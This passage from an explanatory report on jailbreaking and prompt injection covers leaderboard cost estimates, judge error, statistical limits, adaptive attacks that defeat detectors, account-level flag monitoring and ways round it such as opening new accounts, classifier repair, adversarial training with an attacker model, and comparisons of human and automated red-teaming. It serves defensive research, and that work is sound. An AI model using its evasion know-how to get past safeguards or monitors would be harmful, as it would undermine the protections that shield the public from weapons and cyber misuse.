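| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
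| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

Each count is the number of variants that were universal in at least one of the five domains. A variant counts once no matter how many domains it works in, but variants that differ only by a minor addition are counted separately. The 385 guided jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 are therefore not 385 separate weaknesses. The percentages are shares of variants, so they can't be compared with a success rate over attempts or goals.

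Raw counts also understate the value of expert guidance, because the guided search tried half as many variants as the random search. On Grok 4.5, it found about six times as many universal jailbreaks, so its yield per variant was 12 times as high. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the yield was 26 times as high. The guided jailbreaks more often worked in three or more domains, while those from random search tended to work in only one.

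A count of jailbreaks doesn't show how serious each one is. According to Tom's Hardware, the Frontier Model Forum's draft industry scale for rating jailbreaks gives separate scores for how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find.

Timm and colleagues argue that expert guidance exposed the same weaknesses as random search rather than new kinds. Across the ten pairings of a domain with either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two searches' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. Both searches therefore found the same domains weak on the same models, though they may have exploited different flaws. Neither search could have found a flaw that can only be exposed by a technique outside the set of 67.

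### What the costs measure

The $58 and $278 in the table are averages, which the researchers calculate by dividing what they spent by the number of universal jailbreaks found. An attacker may need only one, so they also estimate the cost for someone who tests variants in random order and stops at the first confirmed success:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per variant × variants per success × duplication factor

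The attacker tries each variant eight times and continues to a total of 103 attempts only if at least four of the eight succeed. If 10% of variants pass this screen, the average is 8 + 0.10 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per variant. At $0.10 per attempt, with one variant in 50 working, the search would cost about $88 before any correction for duplicates.

The duplication factor raises the estimate when the successful variants are similar. The factor is a judgement about how exposed a model is, because similarity among the successes doesn't change how many draws, on average, an attacker picking variants at random would need to succeed.

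| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |

These estimates differ from the simpler averages. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost per cyberattack jailbreak of Grok 4.5 at $24, apparently by dividing the spending in that domain by the number of jailbreaks found. Different settings for the estimate change the dollar figures but not the order of the models. All the figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

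Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. Filters outside the models may explain much of this. When the researchers sent the biology requests without a jailbreak, the companies' systems blocked at least 80% of them before the model could answer.

### "The search found nothing, so the model is robust"

FAR.AI doesn't draw this conclusion about Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone who does has to assume that the judge would have recognised a working jailbreak, that the search made enough attempts, that real attackers would choose from the same attacks, and that the tested system is the one people use.

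The judge may well have missed some universal jailbreaks. In a check against human labels, it missed 23.6% of successful attacks and counted 2.3% of failed ones as successes. If those rates applied evenly, a variant that worked on 90% of requests would appear to work on about 69%, which is below the threshold for a universal jailbreak. In biology, where the judge missed a third of successes, even a variant that worked every time would usually miss that threshold.

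The judge's errors probably aren't spread that evenly. Hundreds of variants passed the threshold on Grok 4.5, which suggests that the judge misses fewer of the full, detailed answers that a strong jailbreak produces. But the sample contained no confirmed jailbreaks of a Claude or GPT model, so nobody measured how often the judge misses jailbreaks of those models.

Whether 1,000 attempts are enough depends on the rate one wants to rule out. If a share p of all variants were universal jailbreaks, the chance of finding none in 1,000 random draws would be

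(1 − p)^1000

If 0.3% of variants worked on Claude Fable 5, the chance of finding none would be about 5%. The search therefore supports an upper limit of 0.3% with 95% confidence, assuming that the judge made no mistakes. This is good evidence that Claude Fable 5 differs from Gemini 3.1 Pro, where 1.8% of variants worked. At that rate, the chance of finding none would be less than one in 70 million.

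But a 0.3% limit still allows up to 300,000 working attacks among 100 million variants. The limit is much looser for any one core strategy, because each had only about 43 random variants, and finding no jailbreak among 43 rules out only rates above about 7%.

The $14,200 figure comes from the same kind of calculation. It is better read as a lower limit on the average cost than as the least an attacker would probably have to spend, which is how Timm and colleagues present it. If 0.3% of variants worked, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding one within the first 100. They also give the same figure for every combination of model and domain where they found nothing, so it can't be used to rank those models.

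The 0.3% limit applies only to variants drawn in the same way from the same 67 techniques. Attackers can use other techniques, and they don't have to choose at random. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the expert's choices raised the yield from 1.8% to 46.2%. The expert's 500 failures on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are also useful evidence, but they don't give a statistical limit because they weren't a random sample.

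FAR.AI also held some attacks back and left out those that adapt to the target's replies. Gleave acknowledges in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that FAR.AI deliberately did not make the test as hard as possible.

The tests used direct chat requests, without tools or longer tasks, and the researchers tested Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol only in the week of 13 July 2026. A developer can change its safeguards at any time, and the same model may behave differently in another company's product.

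Using more computing power doesn't necessarily fix these problems, because a search can use all of it in one part of the attack space. OpenAI reports using the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years on one chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. Even so, the UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing up to launch, according to the security company Penligent, although the institute's testers had more access than ordinary customers.

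### Estimating the kinds of attack not yet seen

When a search does find jailbreaks, testers can use the results to estimate how much they have missed. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is a general statistical method and not a finding about jailbreaks:

share belonging to unseen kinds ≈ kinds seen exactly once / all observations

Suppose a search produces 200 successful attacks, and a tester sorts them into 14 kinds. Nine kinds appear several times and five appear once. The estimated share of further successes that would be of a new kind is 5/200, or 2.5%. If 40 kinds had appeared only once, the estimate would be 20%, and the search would be well worth continuing.

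The estimate gives the share of future successes that would be of a new kind, not the number of kinds still to find. That 2.5% could come from one uncommon kind or a hundred very rare ones.

The estimate also depends on how finely the tester sorts the attacks. If every different prompt counts as its own kind, every kind appears once and the estimate is 100%. A search that learns from its results violates the method's assumption of independent draws from an unchanging source. The estimate also excludes attacks that the search can't produce, such as long conversations in a single-turn test. If the search has no successes, the estimate is undefined because the number of successes is its denominator.

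### Vassilev's proof

Sampling can never show that no jailbreak exists. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, claims to prove mathematically that a jailbreak always exists. IEEE Security & Privacy published the paper in May 2026. Vassilev works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which summarises the result as showing that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt.

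The argument adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that a finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved. Vassilev first assumes an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. Its policy blocks infinitely many prompts, since anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt by adding harmless text. A "checker" represents all the system's guardrails. It accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify.

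The proof concerns statements of this form, where x is a blocked prompt and n is a large number:

"Every program that prints x is more than n bits long."

It then goes as follows:

1. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. The policy blocks infinitely many prompts, so the statement is true for infinitely many of them.
2. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for some prompt. Someone could then write a program that goes through every blocked prompt and every possible proof until the checker accepts one, and then prints that prompt.
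3. The program has to store the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, plus a fixed amount of code. If n is a million, storing it takes about 20 bits.
4. For a large enough n, the whole program is therefore shorter than n bits, yet it prints a prompt that no program that short can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't verify any of these statements.

This shows that the checker can't prove some true statements about blocked prompts. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but that doesn't follow from the steps above. The unprovable statement is about the length of the programs that print a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful. A filter can block a prompt without any information about such programs, and the prompts in the proof are by definition ones that the policy already blocks. A guardrail that rejects every prompt would be useless,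 but it is a counterexample to the conclusion because it is finite and can't be jailbroken.

Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which limit prompt length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so in principle a complete list of the harmful ones would be a finite guardrail. Nobody could build it, because checking every possible prompt would take more resources than exist on Earth. The obstacle for a real system is therefore the resources required, which the proof doesn't address.

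Any guardrail that lets useful prompts through may still be breakable in practice. Vassilev's less formal reason to expect this is that people can express the same harmful request in endless ambiguous ways. But a developer who knows that a jailbreak exists still doesn't know how many there are or how long an attacker would take to find one. Vassilev's conclusion would fit both a model that costs $58 to break and one that costs $58 million. He accepts that the proof doesn't show attackers how to find a jailbreak, and told NIST that the practical goal is to make finding new exploits cost more than attackers can afford.

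## Classifiers against attackers who adapt, and repair after a break

How hard a defence is to break depends partly on whether the attacker can adjust to it. A static test sends a fixed set of known attacks and counts how many succeed. In an adaptive attack, the attacker changes the attack to suit the defence, which anyone with a chatbot account can do with some patience.

A static test overstates protection because real attackers don't choose their attacks in the same proportions as the test set. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 attacks of ten kinds. A classifier catches all 990 attacks of nine kinds and misses all ten attacks of the remaining kind, so its detection rate is 99%. An attacker who discovers the gap will use only the kind it misses, and the detection rate against that attacker will be zero.

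Test sets also tend to contain published attacks. A developer may have trained the classifier on the same attacks or similar ones, in which case a high score is weak evidence that it will detect new attacks.

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks against 12 defences, most with attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defences add instructions meant to keep a model on its user's task. As few as 1% of attacks on these two succeeded in a static prompt-injection test, compared with more than 95% when the attacks could adapt. For a third defence, which trains the model to resist injected instructions, the rate rose from 2% to 96%.

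The researchers' programs proposed attacks, scored them, kept the best and tried again, much as other attacker models do. The researchers needed no new kind of attack, but they chose and tuned the method for each defence and gave it plenty of computing power.

Keeping the defence secret helped only a little. MELON, one of the 12 defences, depends on a check that attackers are assumed not to know about. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacking program had no information about the check, and 95% of the time when it had a full description.

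### Four detectors under adaptive attack

Four of the defences were detectors that classify a model's inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. Three of them, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector, are fine-tuned versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018. The fourth, Model Armor, is a proprietary Google product.

After each attempt, the attacking program received the detector's confidence score and whether it had flagged the attempt. When the detectors protected Gemini 2.5 Pro, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Combining several detectors did not stop the attacks either.

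Many of the successful injections read like routine office messages, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also flag many more harmless messages. Nasr and colleagues report that the detectors already had higher false-positive rates than the other defences. False positives make an application less useful even when nobody is attacking it.

These results don't measure the strength of Constitutional Classifiers. The detector tests used prompt injection, which can succeed with one wrong action by the model, whereas someone who wants help with a weapon needs detailed answers to many questions. Most of the detectors were also far smaller than the language models Anthropic uses, and the attacking program had access to confidence scores that a chatbot's customers never see. In February 2026, however, the UK AI Security Institute reported an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks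 against Constitutional Classifiers.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether an attack could break each defence, deliberately ignoring the resources it would take. They consider a defence not robust if any adaptive attack defeats it. That is a sensible standard for a published claim of robustness, but a company running a chatbot also cares whether an attacker can find a working attack before anyone notices. The researchers accept that detectors have some practical value because they block unsophisticated attackers.

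### Watching many queries together

A program that searches for a jailbreak usually fails many times first, and the failures are visible to the company whose model it is attacking. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of attempts, and each attempt has the same independent chance of getting through. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

A classifier that examines one exchange at a time and catches 99% of attacks would probably miss at least one in 100 attempts. But those attempts would raise about 99 flags, while an ordinary user who sent 100 queries would raise 0.05 on average if the false-positive rate were 0.05%.

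The company can use this difference by suspending any account that reaches a set number of flags, which limits the attacker's tries without changing the classifier's accuracy. If the limit is five, the attacker succeeds only if one of the first five attempts gets through, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9%.

The table compares several limits and includes a chemist whose harmless questions trigger the classifier 5% of the time. The figures for both harmless users assume 100 queries.

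| Flags before suspension | Attacker succeeds first | Ordinary user suspended | Chemist suspended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4.9% | 99.4% |
| 5 | 4.9% | About 1 in 450 million | 56% |
| 10 | 9.6% | Practically never | 2.8% |
| 20 | 18% | Practically never | About 1 in 10 million |

A limit of five would suspend more than half of such chemists, though it would be excellent if all harmless users were alike. A limit of ten suspends far fewer of them but roughly doubles the attacker's chance. The best limit depends on how unevenly false alarms are spread across a company's customers, which an average false-positive rate doesn't show.

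Real attackers would probably succeed more often than this table suggests, because they learn from each failed attempt. iAfrica reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure in Gray Swan's tests.

Checks on many exchanges can also run after the conversation has ended. A larger, slower model could read a whole day's exchanges from one account and look for a harmful request split into innocent-looking questions. Anthropic lists offline monitoring among the safeguards for Claude Fable 5, along with classifiers, access controls and the model's own safety training. But the attacker may already have the answer by the time the check finds anything.

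### Accounts, bans and privacy

A limit on flags works less well if the attacker can open new accounts. With a limit of five flags, the attacker in the example has a 4.9% chance of success per account and would need about 20 accounts, on average, to succeed once. That comes to about $400 if each account costs $20, but if accounts are free, the limit only slows the attacker down.

Companies can respond by requiring payment or proof of identity, and by looking for accounts run by the same attacker. These accounts may share payment details. They may also send similar prompts, because an automated search tends to produce many variations on the same text. Twenty new accounts that all send similar flagged prompts within an hour are suspicious, even if none has reached the limit. An attacker who first develops an attack on another model will leave less of this evidence.

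One account may also carry the queries of many people, as when a company builds an app on someone else's model. With a million queries a day and a false-positive rate of 0.05%, that account would raise about 500 false alarms daily. The model's developer would have to look at the rate of flags instead of the total, and a few attackers among the app's users might barely change that rate. Banning the account would cut off every user of the app, so the developer needs the app's operator to identify and block individual attackers.

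Short of banning a suspicious account, a developer can lower the classifier's threshold for it, refuse its requests on one subject, or have a person read the flagged exchanges before deciding. These measures do less harm when the suspicion is wrong, but they give a real attacker more time.

An attacker banned by one company can still move to another, as FAR.AI points out in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the press release for its leaderboard. Someone whose request one model refuses can take it to a model with weaker safeguards.

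All of this monitoring requires records about people, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Counting flags requires only a running total for each account. Comparing prompts across accounts requires the text or some compressed form of it, and detecting a split request requires whole conversations, perhaps from several weeks. Many people tell chatbots about their health or legal troubles, so stored conversations would be valuable to a thief and could harm users if they leaked.

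A company can reduce the risk by deleting records after a fixed period, as Anthropic does after 30 days, and by restricting who may read them. Keeping only flagged exchanges would protect privacy further, but it would also discard the harmless-looking questions that make up a split request. Catching split requests is one of the main reasons to monitor accounts.

### Repairing a classifier

Developers can repair a classifier only after they learn that an attack has beaten it. The classifier's own outputs are of limited help, because it labeled the successful attack harmless. An investigator may still find the attack if the classifier flagged several other messages from the same account shortly before it. Otherwise, developers depend on their own testers, reports from outsiders and jailbreaks posted online.

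Developers often have only a few examples of a new attack. In 2024, researchers proposed a method called rapid response for this situation. A language model writes many variations of each observed attack, and the developer retrains the classifier on them so that it learns to recognise more than the original wording. Anthropic can repair its Constitutional Classifiers in a similar way.

Quick repairs make jailbreaks less valuable. An attack that takes weeks to develop might be worth the effort if it keeps working for a year, but not if it stops working the next day. Developers can't repair a model this way once people have downloaded it, because those people can keep using the old version.

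A repair can also weaken a classifier elsewhere. When Tehabsim and colleagues gave one detector examples of an attack it had been missing, its detection of other attacks on Mistral fell sharply. Developers therefore need to retest a repaired classifier on older attacks and on harmless traffic.

If a repaired classifier catches the attack that prompted the repair, it has passed only a static test. The person who found the attack may need just a small change to make it work again. A better test lets people or an attacker model adjust the attack based on the repaired classifier's responses.

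Developers get many of the examples they need from bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. In July 2026, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a security-reporting platform, for possible cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. 0DIN, a company that runs its own bounty, says it receives hundreds of reports a month. It ranks them with a scoring system modelled on CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of software flaws. 0DIN has also connected the system to Nvidia's garak and Microsoft's PyRIT, two open-source tools for automated red-teaming.

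Bounties reveal only the attacks that people choose to report. Criminals have reasons to keep a working jailbreak to themselves, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks in hacking. A bounty is still useful against criminals if an honest tester finds the same weakness, which is more likely when the weakness is easy to find.

### Training the target against an attacker model

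A developer can also repair the target model by training it on successful attacks, but this has a poor record when the attacks come from a fixed collection. Nasr and colleagues achieved a 100% attack success rate on HarmBench against Circuit Breakers, a jailbreak defence trained on a mixture of generated attacks. They compare this with earlier research on image classifiers, where training on attacks gave meaningful protection only if a program kept searching for new ones while the model trained.

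OpenAI followed that advice on a large scale with GPT-Red, an attacker that trained against several defenders as they learned to resist it. Wallace and colleagues first tested the idea in a smaller experiment, training defenders against three kinds of attacker: a prompted model with fixed weights, the same kind of model but able to test attacks on the defender, and an attacker that learned through self-play. Defenders trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most resistant to prompt injections they had not trained on.

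OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on prompt injections from GPT-Red. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had supplied attacks for each main model since GPT-5.2. The table gives several results for GPT-5.6.

| Test | Who wrote the attacks | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger attacks and unfamiliar tasks, kept out of training | GPT-Red | Resisted more than 50%, and up to 89% |
| Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | GPT-Red | Resisted 95.9% (GPT-5.1: 5.2%) |
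| New attacks on scenarios from a 2025 public competition | GPT-Red, with the chance to try them on GPT-5.6 | Fewer than 4% succeeded |
| Original attacks from the same competition | People | None succeeded |

For the first test, the researchers sorted GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also left some entire datasets out of training, along with every task in which an AI agent writes software. The training carried over to harder attacks and new settings, but the model's resistance rate was not far above 50%, which leaves a lot of room for improvement.

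The comparison with GPT-5.1 probably overstates GPT-Red's contribution. GPT-5.1 had trained substantially against prompt injection, but not against a strong automated attacker. The two models are also several versions apart and differ in other ways. Comparing GPT-5.6 with an otherwise identical model that had never trained on GPT-Red's attacks would isolate GPT-Red's contribution, but the published comparisons are between released models. The smaller experiment is better evidence about the cause, because the researchers controlled which attacker each defender faced.

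The last two rows are the most relevant to whether the gains hold against other attackers. GPT-5.6 resisted all the human attacks, which are independent of GPT-Red. (The grader counted one as a success, but a person checked it and found that it had failed.) But this test is static, because people wrote the attacks before GPT-5.6 existed. GPT-Red's new attacks adapted to GPT-5.6, but the model had already trained against GPT-Red's methods. In a stronger test, people would attack the finished model and have time to study its replies.

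A 4% success rate may also be too high for a model that handles many untrusted documents. Even if each attempt had only a 3% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be 78%. Wallace and colleagues note that their test left out the additional safeguards around OpenAI's products, so real attackers should succeed less often.

The results also provide almost no evidence about jailbreaks, because every one of these tests involves instructions that conflict with what the user or the application's developer wants. The results on jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* and from Barton-Cooper and Gleave are mixed, and they cover the model together with its classifiers and other safeguards, so they can't show how much GPT-Red's training contributed.

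### Deciding what to repair first

A developer with hundreds of jailbreak reports has to choose which weaknesses to fix first. To help with this, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. Kumari explains that the framework ranks successful jailbreaks.

The framework gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3. The table follows the account by Tom's Hardware.

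| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing tools or models already offer | The model is about as capable in cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards |
| Capability scope | The technique works for one specific action or target | The technique works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
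| Ease of deployment | An expert has to guide the model throughout | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Finding the technique takes a lot of money, special access or specialised equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the other two measure likelihood. Adding them gives a rating from low to critical, but capability gain also sets a minimum and a maximum for the result.

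Suppose one jailbreak scores 3 for capability gain and 0, 1 and 0 for the rest, a total of 4. Another scores 1 for capability gain and 2, 3 and 3 for the rest, a total of 9. A simple sum would rank the second far higher, even though the first gives a skilled attacker nearly everything the model can offer and the second adds only a little to what attackers can already do. Using capability gain to set a minimum and maximum score should narrow the gap or reverse the order.

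Capability gain is measured relative to existing tools, so a jailbreak's score can fall without any repair. A similar draft scale that Anthropic published in July 2026 gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have been severe. The same jailbreak would now score zero for capability gain, because every scanner can detect Log4Shell. Developers therefore have to rescore old reports as tools improve.

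The choice of baseline also affects disputes about whether a jailbreak matters at all. On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak that adds no capability over the baseline is rated zero. Anthropic says weaker models could do what Amazon's researchers got from Claude Fable 5, so the incident that led to the model's withdrawal would probably have rated zero. That rating may well be right, but Anthropic proposed the scale just after the incident, and other companies or governments might choose a different baseline. In the Forum's framework, by contrast, a flaw rated zero may still be harmful, and the developer should handle it through ordinary security practices and usage policies.

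The Forum's framework covers only cyber misuse. It has no rating for a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, and its scores would not transfer easily to such cases. For example, a jailbreak gets the top score for scope if it works for two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, but one that works for only a single chemical weapon could still be catastrophic.

Version 1.0 is open for comments until 21 December 2026, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then. A developer also can't tell from a high rating how long a repair will take. Under Anthropic's draft, reviewers can raise a jailbreak's rating if it exploits a basic ability of the model and they expect no quick fix. Until a repair is ready, the developer would have to limit the damage another way, such as by blocking more requests, including harmless ones, or restricting who can use the model.

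## Automated and human red-teaming compared

A developer can pay people to look for jailbreaks, run an attacker model, or do both. Studies comparing the two methods seem to contradict each other, mostly because they measure different things. One method may succeed on more goals, need fewer queries, take less time and money, find more new kinds of attack, or get more harmful help from the model. Doing better on one of these measures is only weak evidence that a method will do better on the rest.

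Suppose a program achieves 80 of 100 jailbreak goals with 40,000 queries, all using variations on one trick. A person achieves 50 of them with 600 queries and six different tricks. The program achieved more goals, but it averaged 500 queries per success, compared with the person's 12. The person also found six weaknesses to repair, compared with the program's one.

### Goals broken

In the study that deals most directly with jailbreaks, Li and colleagues (2024) compared human red-teamers with automated attacks on the same 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. Most of the researchers worked at Scale AI, whose business includes red-teaming. The targets were four defended versions of a small model, Llama-3-8B. Up to three experienced red-teamers tried each request in a chat window, for at most 30 minutes each, without seeing one another's attempts. The researchers ran six published automated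 attacks, including PAIR and GCG, at their default settings, and counted a request as a success if any of the six worked.

Against the three defences that the researchers could test in full, people's success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of all six automated attacks combined. Against the fourth, a closed system called Cygnet, people succeeded on 70.4% of requests. Cygnet's developers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks, though under different conditions. Cygnet had also resisted automated attacks better than one of the open defences did, but it was easier for people to break. A developer who chose between the two by their automated results could therefore have picked the one that was weaker against people.

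The study's design gave people an advantage by letting them talk with the model over several turns, while each program had to succeed in a single turn. About 92% of the successful human jailbreaks used several turns. Li and colleagues left out Crescendo, a multi-turn method, because its code was not yet available, and they advise caution in comparing people with programs. Two of the programs had a different advantage, access to the model's internals. Some attacker models can now hold conversations, so the study is better evidence of a gap in the automated tests of 2024 than of a lasting human lead.

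People also did better than an automated search in a competition that Nasr and colleagues ran alongside their automated attacks on published defences. More than 500 participants tried to plant instructions that would turn an AI agent against its user. The researchers compared the participants with the search in 29 scenarios, each pairing a model with a defence. In every scenario, at least one participant succeeded. The search, which could send up to 800 queries per scenario, succeeded in 69% of them.

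This compares many people with one run of a program. If 200 people attack a scenario and each has a 2% chance of success, there is a 98% chance that at least one succeeds. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, while the search broke 69% and beat the other two. The gap between 75% and 69% is about two scenarios, which could easily be chance.

Nasr and colleagues think the automated search would gain a lot from several independent runs, because its results vary widely between runs. But the human red-teamers could also have done better, since they put more effort into some scenarios than others.

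In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-Red, the attacker it trained through self-play, succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on an internal copy of an earlier public competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) organised the human red-teaming competition and describe it in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* In three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models for prizes totalling $40,000. The organisers hid the models' names and let participants switch between models and scenarios. They added GPT-5.1 only for the second of the two main waves, and it received fewer attempts than the other models. People therefore divided their effort among many targets, while GPT-Red could concentrate on one. Participants also had to keep any sign of the attack out of the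 agent's final reply. If GPT-Red did not have to meet that condition, its task was easier.

The 13% also measures something different from the figures in the organisers' paper, which are success rates per attempt. Those rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found at least one working attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 of the scenarios that counted, so a model with a low rate per attempt can still be broken in every scenario.

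Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, the model GPT-Red started from, without extra training in attack. It did about as well as people when it had to submit a single untested attack, and much better when it could first test attacks on the target. Much of the automated lead doesn't depend on GPT-Red's special training, since an ordinary frontier model with enough tries also beat the recorded human result. The researchers add that their result doesn't show that GPT-Red is universally better than people, who may find scenarios or classes of attack that it would not consider.

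Nasr and colleagues' competition and OpenAI's comparison both measured prompt injection, so they are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks. The 84% figure doesn't show that GPT-Red beats people at jailbreaks, though it might, even with less training on them.

### Queries

The largest dataset seems to put automation clearly ahead. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a website with 30 challenges in attacking language models. In many of them, the user has to make a model reveal a hidden string. Automated work had a success rate of 69.5%, compared with 47.6% for manual work. The researchers work for Dreadnode, the company that runs Crucible and makes tools for automated red-teaming.

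Both figures are the share of cases in which a user who tried a challenge eventually solved it. Fewer than 2% of individual attempts succeeded. The automated figure covers the 347 cases in which the user ran at least one automated session. Users who relied entirely on automation solved 76.9%, and those who mixed the two methods solved 63.1%. The lower rate doesn't mean that mixing methods hurts, because users who fail by hand may then write a script, which puts many of the harder cases in the mixed group.

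The researchers had no direct record of who used a script, so they sorted the sessions afterwards. They labelled a session automated if it had more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within a minute, and manual if it had ten or fewer. They trained a classifier to handle less obvious cases, and the number of requests was its strongest predictor. Two language models then examined the sessions that the classifier flagged as suspicious. Claude 3.7 identified 580 automated sessions and GPT-4o identified 881, so the boundary between automated and manual sessions is uncertain.

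Sorting sessions this way makes persistence part of the definition of automation. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, and manual ones averaged 8. If every attempt had a 1% chance of success, whoever or whatever wrote it, a session of 8 attempts would succeed at least once about 8% of the time, and a session of 472 would do so about 99% of the time. Users who can write a script may also be more skilled than those who can't.

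The data are good evidence that persistence improves an attacker's chances and that automation makes persistence easier, but they don't show that a program writes better attacks than a person. The mix of challenges probably doesn't explain automation's higher success rate, because the automated rate was higher on 25 of the 30 challenges, though some had only one or two automated solutions.

Query counts can also make people look more efficient than they are. Nasr and colleagues found that people were more efficient than the automated search, with the best participant needing as few as 50 queries. That figure appears to include only the successful participant's queries. If 200 people had sent 50 queries each, the target would have received 10,000. A criminal working alone can't count on being the one who succeeds, and a company watching for attacks would see all 10,000 queries.

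### Why success per submission misleads

Comparing people and programs by the share of their submissions that succeed can be very misleading, as a result from the competition run by Nasr and colleagues shows. Participants attacked the same task with and without each defence. The table gives the share of submissions that succeeded for two of the detectors.

| Detector | Model | Without detector | With detector |
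|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.3% | 23.8% |
| PromptGuard | Command A Reasoning | 5.4% | 12.0% |
| PromptGuard | Grok 4 | 1.5% | 8.9% |
| PromptGuard | GPT-5 Mini | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Protect AI | Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 12.8% | 32.5% |
| Protect AI | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 5.1% | 8.0% |

A detector can only block attacks, so adding one should not make a model easier to break. More likely, the mix of submissions changed. The competition scored shorter attacks higher and paid $200 for the shortest one in each challenge, so people who had already succeeded had a reason to keep submitting.

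An invented example shows how this could raise the rate. Without a detector, 100 beginners and ten experts submit ten attacks each. The beginners succeed 1% of the time and the experts 50%, for a total of 60 successes in 1,100 attacks, or 5.5%. Adding a detector lowers the beginners' rate to 0.5% and the experts' to 40%. The beginners give up after two attacks each, but the experts submit 30 each as they shorten their prompts. The overall rate more than quadruples to 24%, or 121 successes in 500 attacks, even though both groups' success rates fell.

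A program's rate has the same weakness, because it depends on when the program stops. A program that stops after its first success will have a lower rate than one that continues with 50 variations of the same attack. Comparing a crowd's rate with a program's combines both problems. The share of attack goals achieved within a fixed budget is a better measure, because repeating an attack that already works doesn't raise it.

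### Hours and money

People can break weak targets quickly. In the study by Li and colleagues, a successful jailbreak took 12.6 to 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence. The median solution on Crucible took 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation. Mulla and colleagues describe manual work as about 5.2 times as fast, though those two medians differ by a factor of nearly eight. They also note that few people would write a script for a challenge they can solve by hand in five minutes, so the automated times come mostly from harder challenges.

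The average time to a successful jailbreak leaves out the time people spend on failed attempts. Suppose ten people each get 30 minutes, and one succeeds after ten minutes while the other nine fail. The average is ten minutes, but the group spent 280 minutes to produce one jailbreak. This may be why Li and colleagues found no consistent relation between how often a defence failed and how long the successful attacks took.

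Stronger defences take people much longer to break. Davies's team at the UK AI Security Institute needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse, and Anthropic's bounty hunters reported an average of 27 hours for each complete attack on its older classifiers. These tests set different standards for success, so the times aren't directly comparable, but they do show that jailbreaking a model on a weapons question behind a classifier takes a person far more time than on an ordinary harmful request.

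Competitions can make human red-teaming look cheaper than it is. The competition described by Dziemian and colleagues paid about $4.60 in prizes for each of its 8,648 successful attacks, or about $86 per participant. Anthropic's first bounty programme paid only about $20 per hour of participants' time. A developer who hired skilled people at ordinary wages would pay much more.

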